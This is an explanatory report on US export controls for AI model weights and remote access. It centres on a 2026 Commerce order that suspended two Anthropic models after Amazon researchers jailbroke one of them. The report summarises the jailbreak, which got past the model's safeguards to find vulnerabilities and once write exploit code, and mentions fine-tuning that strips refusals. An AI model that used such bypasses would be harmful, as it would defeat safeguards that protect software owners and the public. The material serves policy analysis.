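# Export Controls on AI Software and the Limits of Preventing Illicit Copying and Tampering

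## AI software, export controls and tampering: the basic terms

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who abroad may have them. In the United States, the main rules for commercial goods with possible military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The State Department controls weapons exports under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Since 2022 BIS has used the EAR to restrict sales of the advanced chips that AI developers need, and since January 2025 the US government has tried to use the same powers over AI models. But models are software, which people can copy, imitate and alter far more easily than a chip or a machine tool.

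### What AI software consists of

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that first put some models on the US control list, describes how developers make one. They design the architecture, which is the choice and arrangement of the operations, and write it as code. The program produces nothing useful until they train it, feeding it large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. Those numbers are the model weights. BIS singled out the weights as the valuable part because architectures and supporting code are often public and can be much easier to reverse engineer than new weights are to train. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that weights allow anyone with enough computing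 power to run their own copy of the model.

A commercial service adds safeguards so that the model refuses harmful or forbidden requests. Some are filters, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Others come from training and are part of the weights. Someone who copies only the weights does not get the filters, which run on the developer's servers, and can try to remove the safeguards that came from training.

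A foreign user can get access to AI software in three ways. First, the user can hold the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed-weight model does not release them. Closed weights may still cross borders lawfully, since BIS accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Second, the user can send requests through an API, the interface to a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. The user gets answers but not the weights, and the developer can close the account. Third, the software can come inside a product, such as a drone that recognises targets. The buyer then physically has the weights and code, and whether anyone can read or change them depends on how well the maker has locked the device.

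### Licences and the four kinds of transfer

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transfer. To determine whether it needs one, an exporter follows the steps in BIS's *About Licensing*. The exporter checks whether the EAR cover the item, finds the item's classification on the control list, and then checks the destination country, end user and end use. It also checks whether an exception makes a licence unnecessary.

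BIS's *Part 734* sets the scope of the EAR. They apply to everything in the United States, to American-made items wherever they are, and to some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Most of these items need no licence for most destinations. The EAR do not cover published software and information, so an open-weight model is generally outside them once anyone may download it. BIS can also send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without a general rule. It used such letters to block chip sales to China before anyone applied export controls to model access.

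The sender is responsible for applying for an export licence. Under BIS's *§ 748.4 Basic guidance related to applying for a license*, only a person in the United States may apply to export from the United States, normally the American party with the authority to decide on and control the shipment. A foreign buyer can arrange for an American agent to apply on its behalf. If the item later moves between two foreign countries, either the American or the foreign party may apply. Applicants must name everyone involved, and they cannot apply retroactively. An exporter who has already shipped without a required licence must write to BIS's enforcement office and explain. The procedure relies on a sender who knows that something is leaving and is willing to report it, whereas a thief is unknown to the authorities and unlikely to apply.

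The regulations distinguish four kinds of transfer. The examples below assume that the item is one for which BIS requires a licence.

| Term | Meaning under the EAR | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or transmitting an item out of the United States by any means | A Californian developer uploads closed weights to a server in Frankfurt |
| Re-export | Sending an item that the EAR cover from one foreign country to another | The Frankfurt operator copies the weights to a partner in Dubai |
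| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The Frankfurt operator gives the weights to another German firm |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An engineer in San Francisco shows unpublished training methods to a colleague on a work visa |

The deemed export is the least intuitive of these, since it can happen without any file being transferred. Boston College's glossary *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways it can occur. Under the EAR, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The arms regulations count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. An engineer who gave up Iranian citizenship and is now Canadian would be treated as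 Canadian under the EAR, but as both Iranian and Canadian under the arms regulations.

Deemed exports cover "technology" and source code, which people can read, but not object code, which machines run. Weights are not quite either kind of code. Rozenshtein treats them as technology. If that is right, a control on weights that never leave the developer's servers would first affect the developer's own employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some of them may be the researchers best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

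An in-country transfer can also happen without anything moving. A November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips when someone knows they will serve a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the requirement extends to later changes of use. A data centre in a third country could therefore need a licence for chips it already has when it takes on such a customer.

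Export regulations for software control access to its readable contents more than movement of the file. Under BIS's definitions, sending unclassified software abroad is not an export if it is protected by strong end-to-end encryption, no third party has the key, and nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. But handing over the password or key requires the same authorisation as handing over the software if the person doing it knows that an unauthorised release will follow.

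### Theft, imitation, alteration and unauthorised use

Public arguments about "stolen" AI often confuse four acts that give the wrongdoer different things and fall under different bodies of law. Illicit copying covers stealing a model's weights and reproducing its abilities from its answers, when doing either breaks the law or the supplier's terms. Tampering means altering AI software so that it does what its supplier or licence forbids.

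Theft of weights gives the thief the complete model. An intruder may break into a server, or an employee may copy the file. In the United States the obvious charges are theft of trade secrets and unauthorised access to a computer, and neither depends on the weights crossing a border. Export law also applies if the weights are a controlled item. BIS requires authorisation for any act that releases controlled technology or software "to yourself or another person", so a foreign hacker who takes controlled weights with a stolen password commits an export violation as well as a computer crime. The export violation gives prosecutors another charge and BIS's own investigators a reason to take part, but it does not make the file harder to steal.

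In imitation, a rival sends many questions to a model through its API and trains another model on the answers, a method called distillation. No weights are transferred, and the copy behaves like the original without being identical to it. The developer's main legal tool is its contract with the customer, which commonly forbids using answers to build a competitor. Computer-crime law may also apply if the rival uses fraudulent accounts. Export law offers less protection, though perhaps some. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers a model's answers when they would help someone mount a cyberattack. The argument would not cover a million worked answers in algebra or ordinary programming, which can also train a rival model.

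Someone who alters AI software starts with a copy they already have, lawfully or not. The most common method is fine-tuning, further training that changes how a model behaves, for instance so that it no longer refuses certain requests. Export rules govern transfers, so they do not ordinarily stop a lawful holder from retraining a model on its own machines. To prevent that, the supplier has to rely on its software licence, a private contract separate from the government's export licence. Export law does apply when the altered model is transferred again or passes to a new user or use, or when the government has made its permission conditional on leaving the software unaltered. BIS addressed altered copies in its entry for closed weights, ECCN 4E091, which expressly included foreign-made versions that someone had fine-tuned or compressed. BIS removed the entry in November 2026.

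Unauthorised use requires no copy. A person in a barred country can open an account under a false name, or an approved customer can share a login. A jailbreak is also unauthorised use, although people often describe it as tampering. The user words or arranges requests so that the safeguards fail, but the weights don't change. Contract law applies to all of these cases and computer-crime law to some, but it is unsettled whether export law applies. Rozenshtein considers it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export, because the controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export jurisdiction to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not plainly provide that power. The November 2026 rule addresses remote use by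 requiring licences for chips and their associated software and technology. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from evading chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

Export law applies most clearly when someone deliberately sends a model's weights abroad. It also applies to theft, alongside other laws, and to alteration, mostly when the altered version is transferred to someone else. It covers imitation and remote use only under disputed interpretations.

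### Why a file is harder to control than a chip

Chips suit export control about as well as any modern product. A few factories make nearly all the high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and circuit-printing machines. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that this concentration makes new production fairly easy to track. Each chip also has a serial number and can be in only one place, so an inspector can count the chips in a building or, as a last resort, check that they are disconnected. Smugglers still get around the controls by moving chips without leaving records that would let anyone trace them, and Barnett expects chips already sold to be much harder to track than new ones. But smuggling does not copy chips, so a seller has one fewer for each chip lost to a smuggler.

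A set of weights is a file. Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at around one terabyte, and newer ones may be somewhat bigger. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, as having 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing, and the copy works just as well.

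There is also usually no single original to guard. Developers train large models as many simultaneous copies on different machines and save versions along the way. Barnett argues that once a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to anyone else that every copy is gone, even if it is. A breach is therefore close to irreversible for a government. Seizing a smuggled chip takes it away from the smuggler, but a government that seizes a drive of stolen weights can't tell from the drive whether other copies remain.

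Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids most of the expense of developing it. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. The thief still needs some chips, and a government or company that wants to serve millions of people with a stolen model needs a great many. Controls on hardware therefore limit the use of stolen software, even where controls on the software have failed.

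Software is easier to control than chips in one respect. Nobody can recall a chip once it has been exported, but a developer that offers its model only through an API can withdraw it everywhere within hours, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after a letter from the Commerce Department. The developer loses this ability if the model's weights leave its control.

### What a control has to get through

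An employee might copy a closed model's weights to a drive and fly home to another country with it. For an export control to deal with this, a regulator must first define the controlled item in terms that cover this model, exclude the thousands of harmless ones, and still apply after someone retrains it. The control must then bar the transfer. A licence requirement is enough to stop the company, which has lawyers and could lose its business, but stopping the employee requires security measures that prevent copying, or at least a fear of getting caught.

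If the drive leaves anyway, someone has to detect the theft. The company still has its own copy, so the evidence will be an odd log entry or, months later, a foreign product that behaves suspiciously like the company's own. Investigators must then identify the thief, even though the log may show only a shared account and the file may since have passed to other people. They must also be able to reach and punish the thief, who may live in a country whose government will not extradite suspects and may even have commissioned the theft.

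A theft is punished only if the company notices it, investigators identify the culprit, and a court can reach that person. If each step succeeded half the time, seven in eight thefts would go unpunished. These figures are invented, and they are generous for thefts with a foreign state behind them.

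## Which AI software needs an export licence

No entry on the US control list now covers AI model weights specifically. ECCN 4E091 did so on paper from January 2025 to November 2026, but BIS never enforced it. The entry is still worth studying closely because whoever drafts a successor will also have to decide how to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one and how to treat models that anyone can download.

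### Counting training operations

Control lists usually define an item by a measurable property, such as a chip's speed. A model's abilities are harder to measure, so BIS set a threshold of 10²⁶ mathematical operations used in training. It reasoned that, for a given architecture, more computation generally produces a better model. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so they would know in advance whether a model would cross the threshold. BIS thought it would be useless to control models below 10²⁶ because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers.

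The entry included a method for counting operations. Passing one token (a word or part of a word) through a model with N weights takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, so a model with one trillion weights, all used for every token, reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

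A developer could have kept its count low by training on another model's answers. To prevent this, BIS required extra counting when more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model. The developer then had to include the operations that produced the data and, if the other model was closed, the operations that trained that model. An imitation of a closed model above the threshold would therefore usually have exceeded the threshold too, even if it took little computation to train. But the count depended on the developer's honesty about its data, and a company that had copied a rival in breach of the rival's terms would have had a strong reason to lie.

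### The exclusion for published weights

The entry covered closed weights only, since the EAR do not apply to published software. Section 734.7 treats unclassified software as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. If a Californian company posts its weights on a website open to everyone, they count as published, and an engineer in Beijing can download them without anyone needing a licence. If the company instead keeps the weights unpublished and sends them privately to that engineer, the EAR apply. A company that made people promise not to pass the file on would arguably not have published it.

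The exclusion is much older than modern AI and protects ordinary scientific publishing. It also reflects a practical limit, since a licence requirement can't undo the release of a file that thousands of people already have. BIS could have tried to write a special rule for weights, as it has for some published encryption software, but in January 2025 it decided that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now". It pointed to small research groups that study safety and small companies that build translation tools. BIS knew of no open-weight model that had used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the decision exempted no model it knew of at the time.

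Open models also determined which closed models needed a licence. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. Each better open release would have raised this threshold, so a strong release by a Chinese company would have exempted American closed models of similar ability.

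BIS also let people train published models further without bringing them under the entry, provided the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.) Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer operations than this limit allows.

### Why compute thresholds age

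Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the operations needed for a given ability halve every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ by January 2027, so a developer could export a model as capable as those BIS had worried about while staying well below the threshold. Computing budgets also grow, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models that have become unremarkable.

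The exemption tied to open models addressed only the second problem. To give exporters certainty, BIS specified that improvements in training methods should not lower the number of operations in that exemption. The threshold could rise as open models improved, but nothing in the entry would have lowered it below 10²⁶ operations.

Counting only training compute also misses the computation a model does after training. A developer can often get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Testing a model's abilities directly would avoid this problem, but the results come only after the developer has spent the money on training, and they depend on how hard the testers try. A compute threshold is better for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely than for deciding which ones are dangerous. BIS acknowledged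 that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

### Allies, foreign companies and employees

BIS required a licence to send covered weights to any country, even an ally. It argued that one leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model's full abilities, so it wanted to examine every recipient. But it exempted companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories, including Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The exemption depended on both where the company's ultimate parent was headquartered and where the weights went.

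| Who would receive the weights | Treatment under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| An American developer's own data centre in Brazil | No licence if the site met BIS's security conditions |
| A German company's data centre in Germany | No licence if the site met BIS's security conditions |
| A Brazilian company's data centre in Germany | Licence required, and BIS would normally refuse |
| An American company's data centre in China | Licence required, with no exemption available |
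| A customer who only sends requests through an API | No new restriction |

The rule also avoided most of the problems that deemed exports might have caused developers. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies did not need a licence to show covered weights to permanent regular employees of any nationality. A laboratory in San Francisco could have kept its Indian and Chinese researchers on the same projects.

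If a developer outside the United States trained a closed model above the line on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the model's weights were subject to the EAR too. BIS considered it impossible to train such a model without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. A French company could therefore have needed a US licence to send its own model to a customer in India, which was not among the 18.

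The same provision formally covered a closed model that a Chinese laboratory had trained on smuggled chips. But that laboratory would not have applied for a licence, and BIS had no inspectors in its data centre. The provision would mostly have bound foreign companies that wanted to stay on good terms with the United States.

American cloud companies had a related duty, because a foreign company could set up a subsidiary in the United States, rent computers there to train a model and send the weights home. BIS told cloud providers to treat training a covered model for such a subsidiary as a warning sign, unless the parent was from an allied country. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, because otherwise they might be helping with a violation.

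### Security conditions for weights stored abroad

The exemption for allied companies came with unusually specific security requirements, set out in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online archive's copy of the regulations. The data centre had to meet the federal government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could not have windows. The operator needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. It also needed hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering.

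Other conditions dealt with copying. The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to work out the data rate that each connection through which someone could reach the weights needed for its legitimate purpose, and cap the connection at that rate. If the permitted rate would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-secured API. Extracting a 1.4-terabyte model in six months takes about 90 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

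The operator also had to vet people who could enter the data centre without an escort. It had to reject anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, and do extra checks on people who had worked for companies from those countries.

These are sensible precautions against theft, but BIS applied them only to weights stored abroad. A developer that kept its weights in California was not exporting anything, so the exemption did not require it to take them. A foreign intruder could have attacked the copy at the developer's headquarters instead of the well-guarded one in Frankfurt.

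### From non-enforcement to removal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions. In May 2025 the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule.

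This announcement prevented enforcement of the rule, but the rule's text, including 4E091, stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Many accounts nevertheless call the announcement the rescission. BIS formally removed most of the text in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, and confirmed there that it had never enforced the earlier rule.

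The long interval caused some confusion, because the January 2025 rule had also rewritten older controls on chips. Morrison Foerster describe continuing doubt over whether provisions that restated earlier guidance were still valid. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that on 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that a 2023 licence requirement still applied to chips for the overseas subsidiaries of companies based in China. The November rule kept two parts of the January 2025 rule, neither of which covers model weights: an exception for companies that manufacture chips and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips.

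### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS had a legal reason to apply the new rule to a data centre's chips instead of the rental of computing power. It had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company the same chips that an exporter could not ship to China without a licence. Now anyone who supplies a data centre with such chips needs a licence if they know it will give companies from Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power.

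That amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to compare chips. It equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. If those chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A single customer below the limit therefore can't train a leading model at anywhere near a competitive pace, but it can run one, including a stolen or imitated one.

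BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts on social media, because it did not think they posed the same threat.

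The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS is relying partly on foreign governments for enforcement. It warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export rules.

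None of this puts a licence requirement on a finished model. If a developer lawfully trains a closed model in Singapore, the November rule does not stop the developer from sending the weights to Beijing. With 4E091 gone, closed weights in the United States probably fall into the default category for items that the EAR cover but the control list does not name. Exporters need a licence for that category mainly for dealings with embargoed countries, barred parties or prohibited uses such as weapons of mass destruction. The US arms embargo on China does not create a general licence requirement for the default category, so a civilian company there could in principle receive the weights of a leading American model without a licence.

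In practice, developers guard those weights for commercial reasons, and BIS can still block a particular transfer with an is-informed letter. But officials must learn of the plan in time to send one, and the letter binds only the company that receives it.

### Answers as controlled technology

A model's answers may be controlled technology even if its weights are not. An engineer who explains over the telephone how to make a controlled part has exported technology if the listener is abroad. By the same reasoning, a company whose model gives a foreign user that explanation has also exported technology. This reasoning would apply however much computation was used to train the model, and it would still apply after the removal of 4E091.

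The clearest example is cyberattacks, which Rozenshtein raises. The control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's protections, so a model that designed such a program for a foreign user might be supplying controlled technology. But the entry excludes information shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Whether an answer requires a licence could therefore depend on whether the user is an attacker or a defender, which the developer often can't tell.

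The exclusion for published information weakens the argument further. Much of what a model tells its users is already in textbooks and on public websites, and repeating it is not a controlled export. A model may combine public facts into a method that nobody has published, but developers would find it hard to check each answer for this before sending it. The control list also generally covers only the information responsible for an item's controlled performance, which leaves out most general engineering help. The argument supports filtering a small range of dangerous answers, but it is a poor basis for requiring a licence for the whole model. It also depends on the unsettled question of when remote use counts as an export.

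### The 2020 control on satellite-image software

In January 2020, five years before 4E091, BIS tried to define a kind of AI software by its function. It began to control certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images, and exporting that software to any destination except Canada required a licence. The software had to let a user mark examples through a graphical interface, adjust them for scale, colour and rotation, train a particular type of network on them, and then find similar objects by matching their rotational patterns. This definition was so narrow that it excluded a program that did the same work without a graphical interface.

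This avoided the problem of thresholds going out of date but created another, since programmers can redesign software more easily than regulators can rewrite an entry. BIS also placed the control in a temporary category, where controls last one year unless renewed. It renewed the control in January 2021, but ordinary renewals could extend it only to January 2023. To extend it further, the head of BIS had to find that doing so served national security or foreign policy. Without that finding or a move to a permanent entry, the software returns to the default category.

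### China, Europe and the Wassenaar Arrangement

China also lists AI software by function. In August 2020 it added several AI entries to its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, including one for technology that recommends personalised content based on data analysis. The United States was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok, and the new entry gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm. A company exporting restricted technology needs approval before it begins serious negotiations, and then a licence for the contract. The entries have no compute threshold, which leaves officials considerable discretion. They have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of their leading models.

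Most Western controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, follow lists that the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus. These lists have no entry for model weights as such, and they exclude software in the public domain, much as section 734.7 does. Russia is a member and can block additions. Partly for that reason, Britain in 2024 and the EU in 2025 added controls on quantum computers and chipmaking technology without that consensus, but neither added model weights in those revisions. Britain and the EU can also require a licence for unlisted software when it is meant for weapons of mass destruction or, in embargoed countries, for military use. As under the American rules, this requirement can stop a transfer only if an official or exporter knows about the intended use.

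## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals from using two of them. Earlier AI controls had restricted chips or, nominally, model weights. This order restricted the use of models that ran on Anthropic's own service, and Rozenshtein considers it the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

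### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

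The order was an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's alert, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners inside the United States, including people on work or student visas but not permanent residents.

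Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no details of the security concern. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that a customer later claimed in court that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter had not asked for a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could only exclude foreigners by excluding everyone. Its other models stayed available.

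The government did not publish the letter, so outside lawyers had to guess at its legal grounds until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites the Wall Street Journal's reporting that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House.

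Rozenshtein reports the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the bypass opened up Fable's full hacking ability, including finding flaws unknown to the software's makers and writing working code to exploit them.

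Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. By 30 June, after reviewing Amazon's report with the government, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

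If those tests are right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers, since the US government cannot withdraw a Chinese model. But the tests come from a company that was trying to get its product back on sale, and they cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, not what a skilled attacker might have obtained by using the technique on a harder target. Sacks's account has a bigger gap, because the government never published evidence that would let outsiders judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be hard to reconcile with talk of a cyber weapon, though this account also comes from Anthropic.

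A separate report that a China-linked group had gained access rests on a single source. Neither of Anthropic's two statements mentions it.

Part of the disagreement was about how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify a recall. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin for error. A minor jailbreak gets one of those requests through. A worse one unlocks a particular harmful behaviour, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable, although it expected that someone eventually would. It argued that if every company had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all frontier model releases would halt, because no frontier model resists every jailbreak.

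Neither the government nor the industry had an agreed standard for when a jailbreak requires action. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily other people could find the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models really can do the same things.

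### Why Anthropic could not block only foreigners

An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and internet address, none of which shows citizenship. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in Ohio has an American address and an American bank card. An American on holiday in Lisbon appears to be in Portugal, and someone in Shanghai can route a connection through Chicago. Anthropic could have demanded passports, but it said hundreds of millions of people were using the recalled model, and it had only one evening to check them. Even a passport check would identify only the person who opened the account, who may not be the person using it.

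Users' nationality is harder to check when the customer is a business. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of their AI users. A fuller copy on Mondaq explains that checking logins would not be enough. Companies build models into internal tools and let automated agents send requests, so a foreign employee may use a controlled model indirectly and without knowing it.

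Suppose an American bank has an internal assistant that sends 3,000 employees' questions to Fable through one API account. Anthropic sees a single American customer. The bank could in principle use its personnel records to block its foreign employees from the assistant, but it would first have to find out which of its programs call the model and who can use each one. That might take some weeks, even if the bank cooperated.

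The order stopped lawful use very quickly because one company, Anthropic, controlled the servers and had a great deal to lose by disobeying. It did not help Anthropic find the people the government was worried about. Any foreign intelligence officer using a false American identity lost access on 12 June only because everyone else did. If Anthropic had been able to block only the customers who said they were foreign, such an officer would have kept access, while a Canadian lawyer using her real name would have lost it.

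### How the controls came off

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense because Mythos had a short list of known customers whom officials could approve by name, while Fable was open to anyone with an account.

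On the same day, according to Mayer Brown, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request, without an export order.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide from 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed widening access with the government. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

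Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, and assign technical staff to help them. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and to work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

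The repair was a new classifier that filters for the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before.

This classifier applies to Americans and foreigners alike, so an order aimed at foreigners ended up restricting what every user could do. Anthropic still had not announced a way to tell users apart by nationality. The licence requirement mattered mainly because it put pressure on Anthropic.

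### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The letter relied on two legal provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown think the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk, but they know of no earlier case in which BIS used grounds like these to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

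A narrower rule would be easy to evade, as the government could point out, because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian. But the letter had the same weakness, since it did not restrict Americans and the officer can pose as an American just as well.

The other provision is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, a description that fits a leading AI model more easily. However, neither provision establishes that using a model counts as exporting it, and the order reaches ordinary customers only if it does.

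The letter controlled two acts that raise different problems: "sending or taking" the models out of the United States, and "release of the model" to a foreign national.

When a user in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer goes to Canada. BIS had long treated this kind of arrangement as a service. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluded that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. They were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed the letter. On the older view, the user in Toronto has used Fable without being sent it, just like someone abroad who fills in a form on an American tax website.

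The deemed-export rule covers foreigners in the United States only when technology or source code is released to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal something about the technology. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and potential access does not count. The Harvard essay argues that an ordinary user of Fable learns nothing about the technology, since the weights, architecture and source code stay hidden. The essay says Anthropic's engineers probably do receive a release if they work directly with the weights, so the order had a stronger legal basis when it applied to them.

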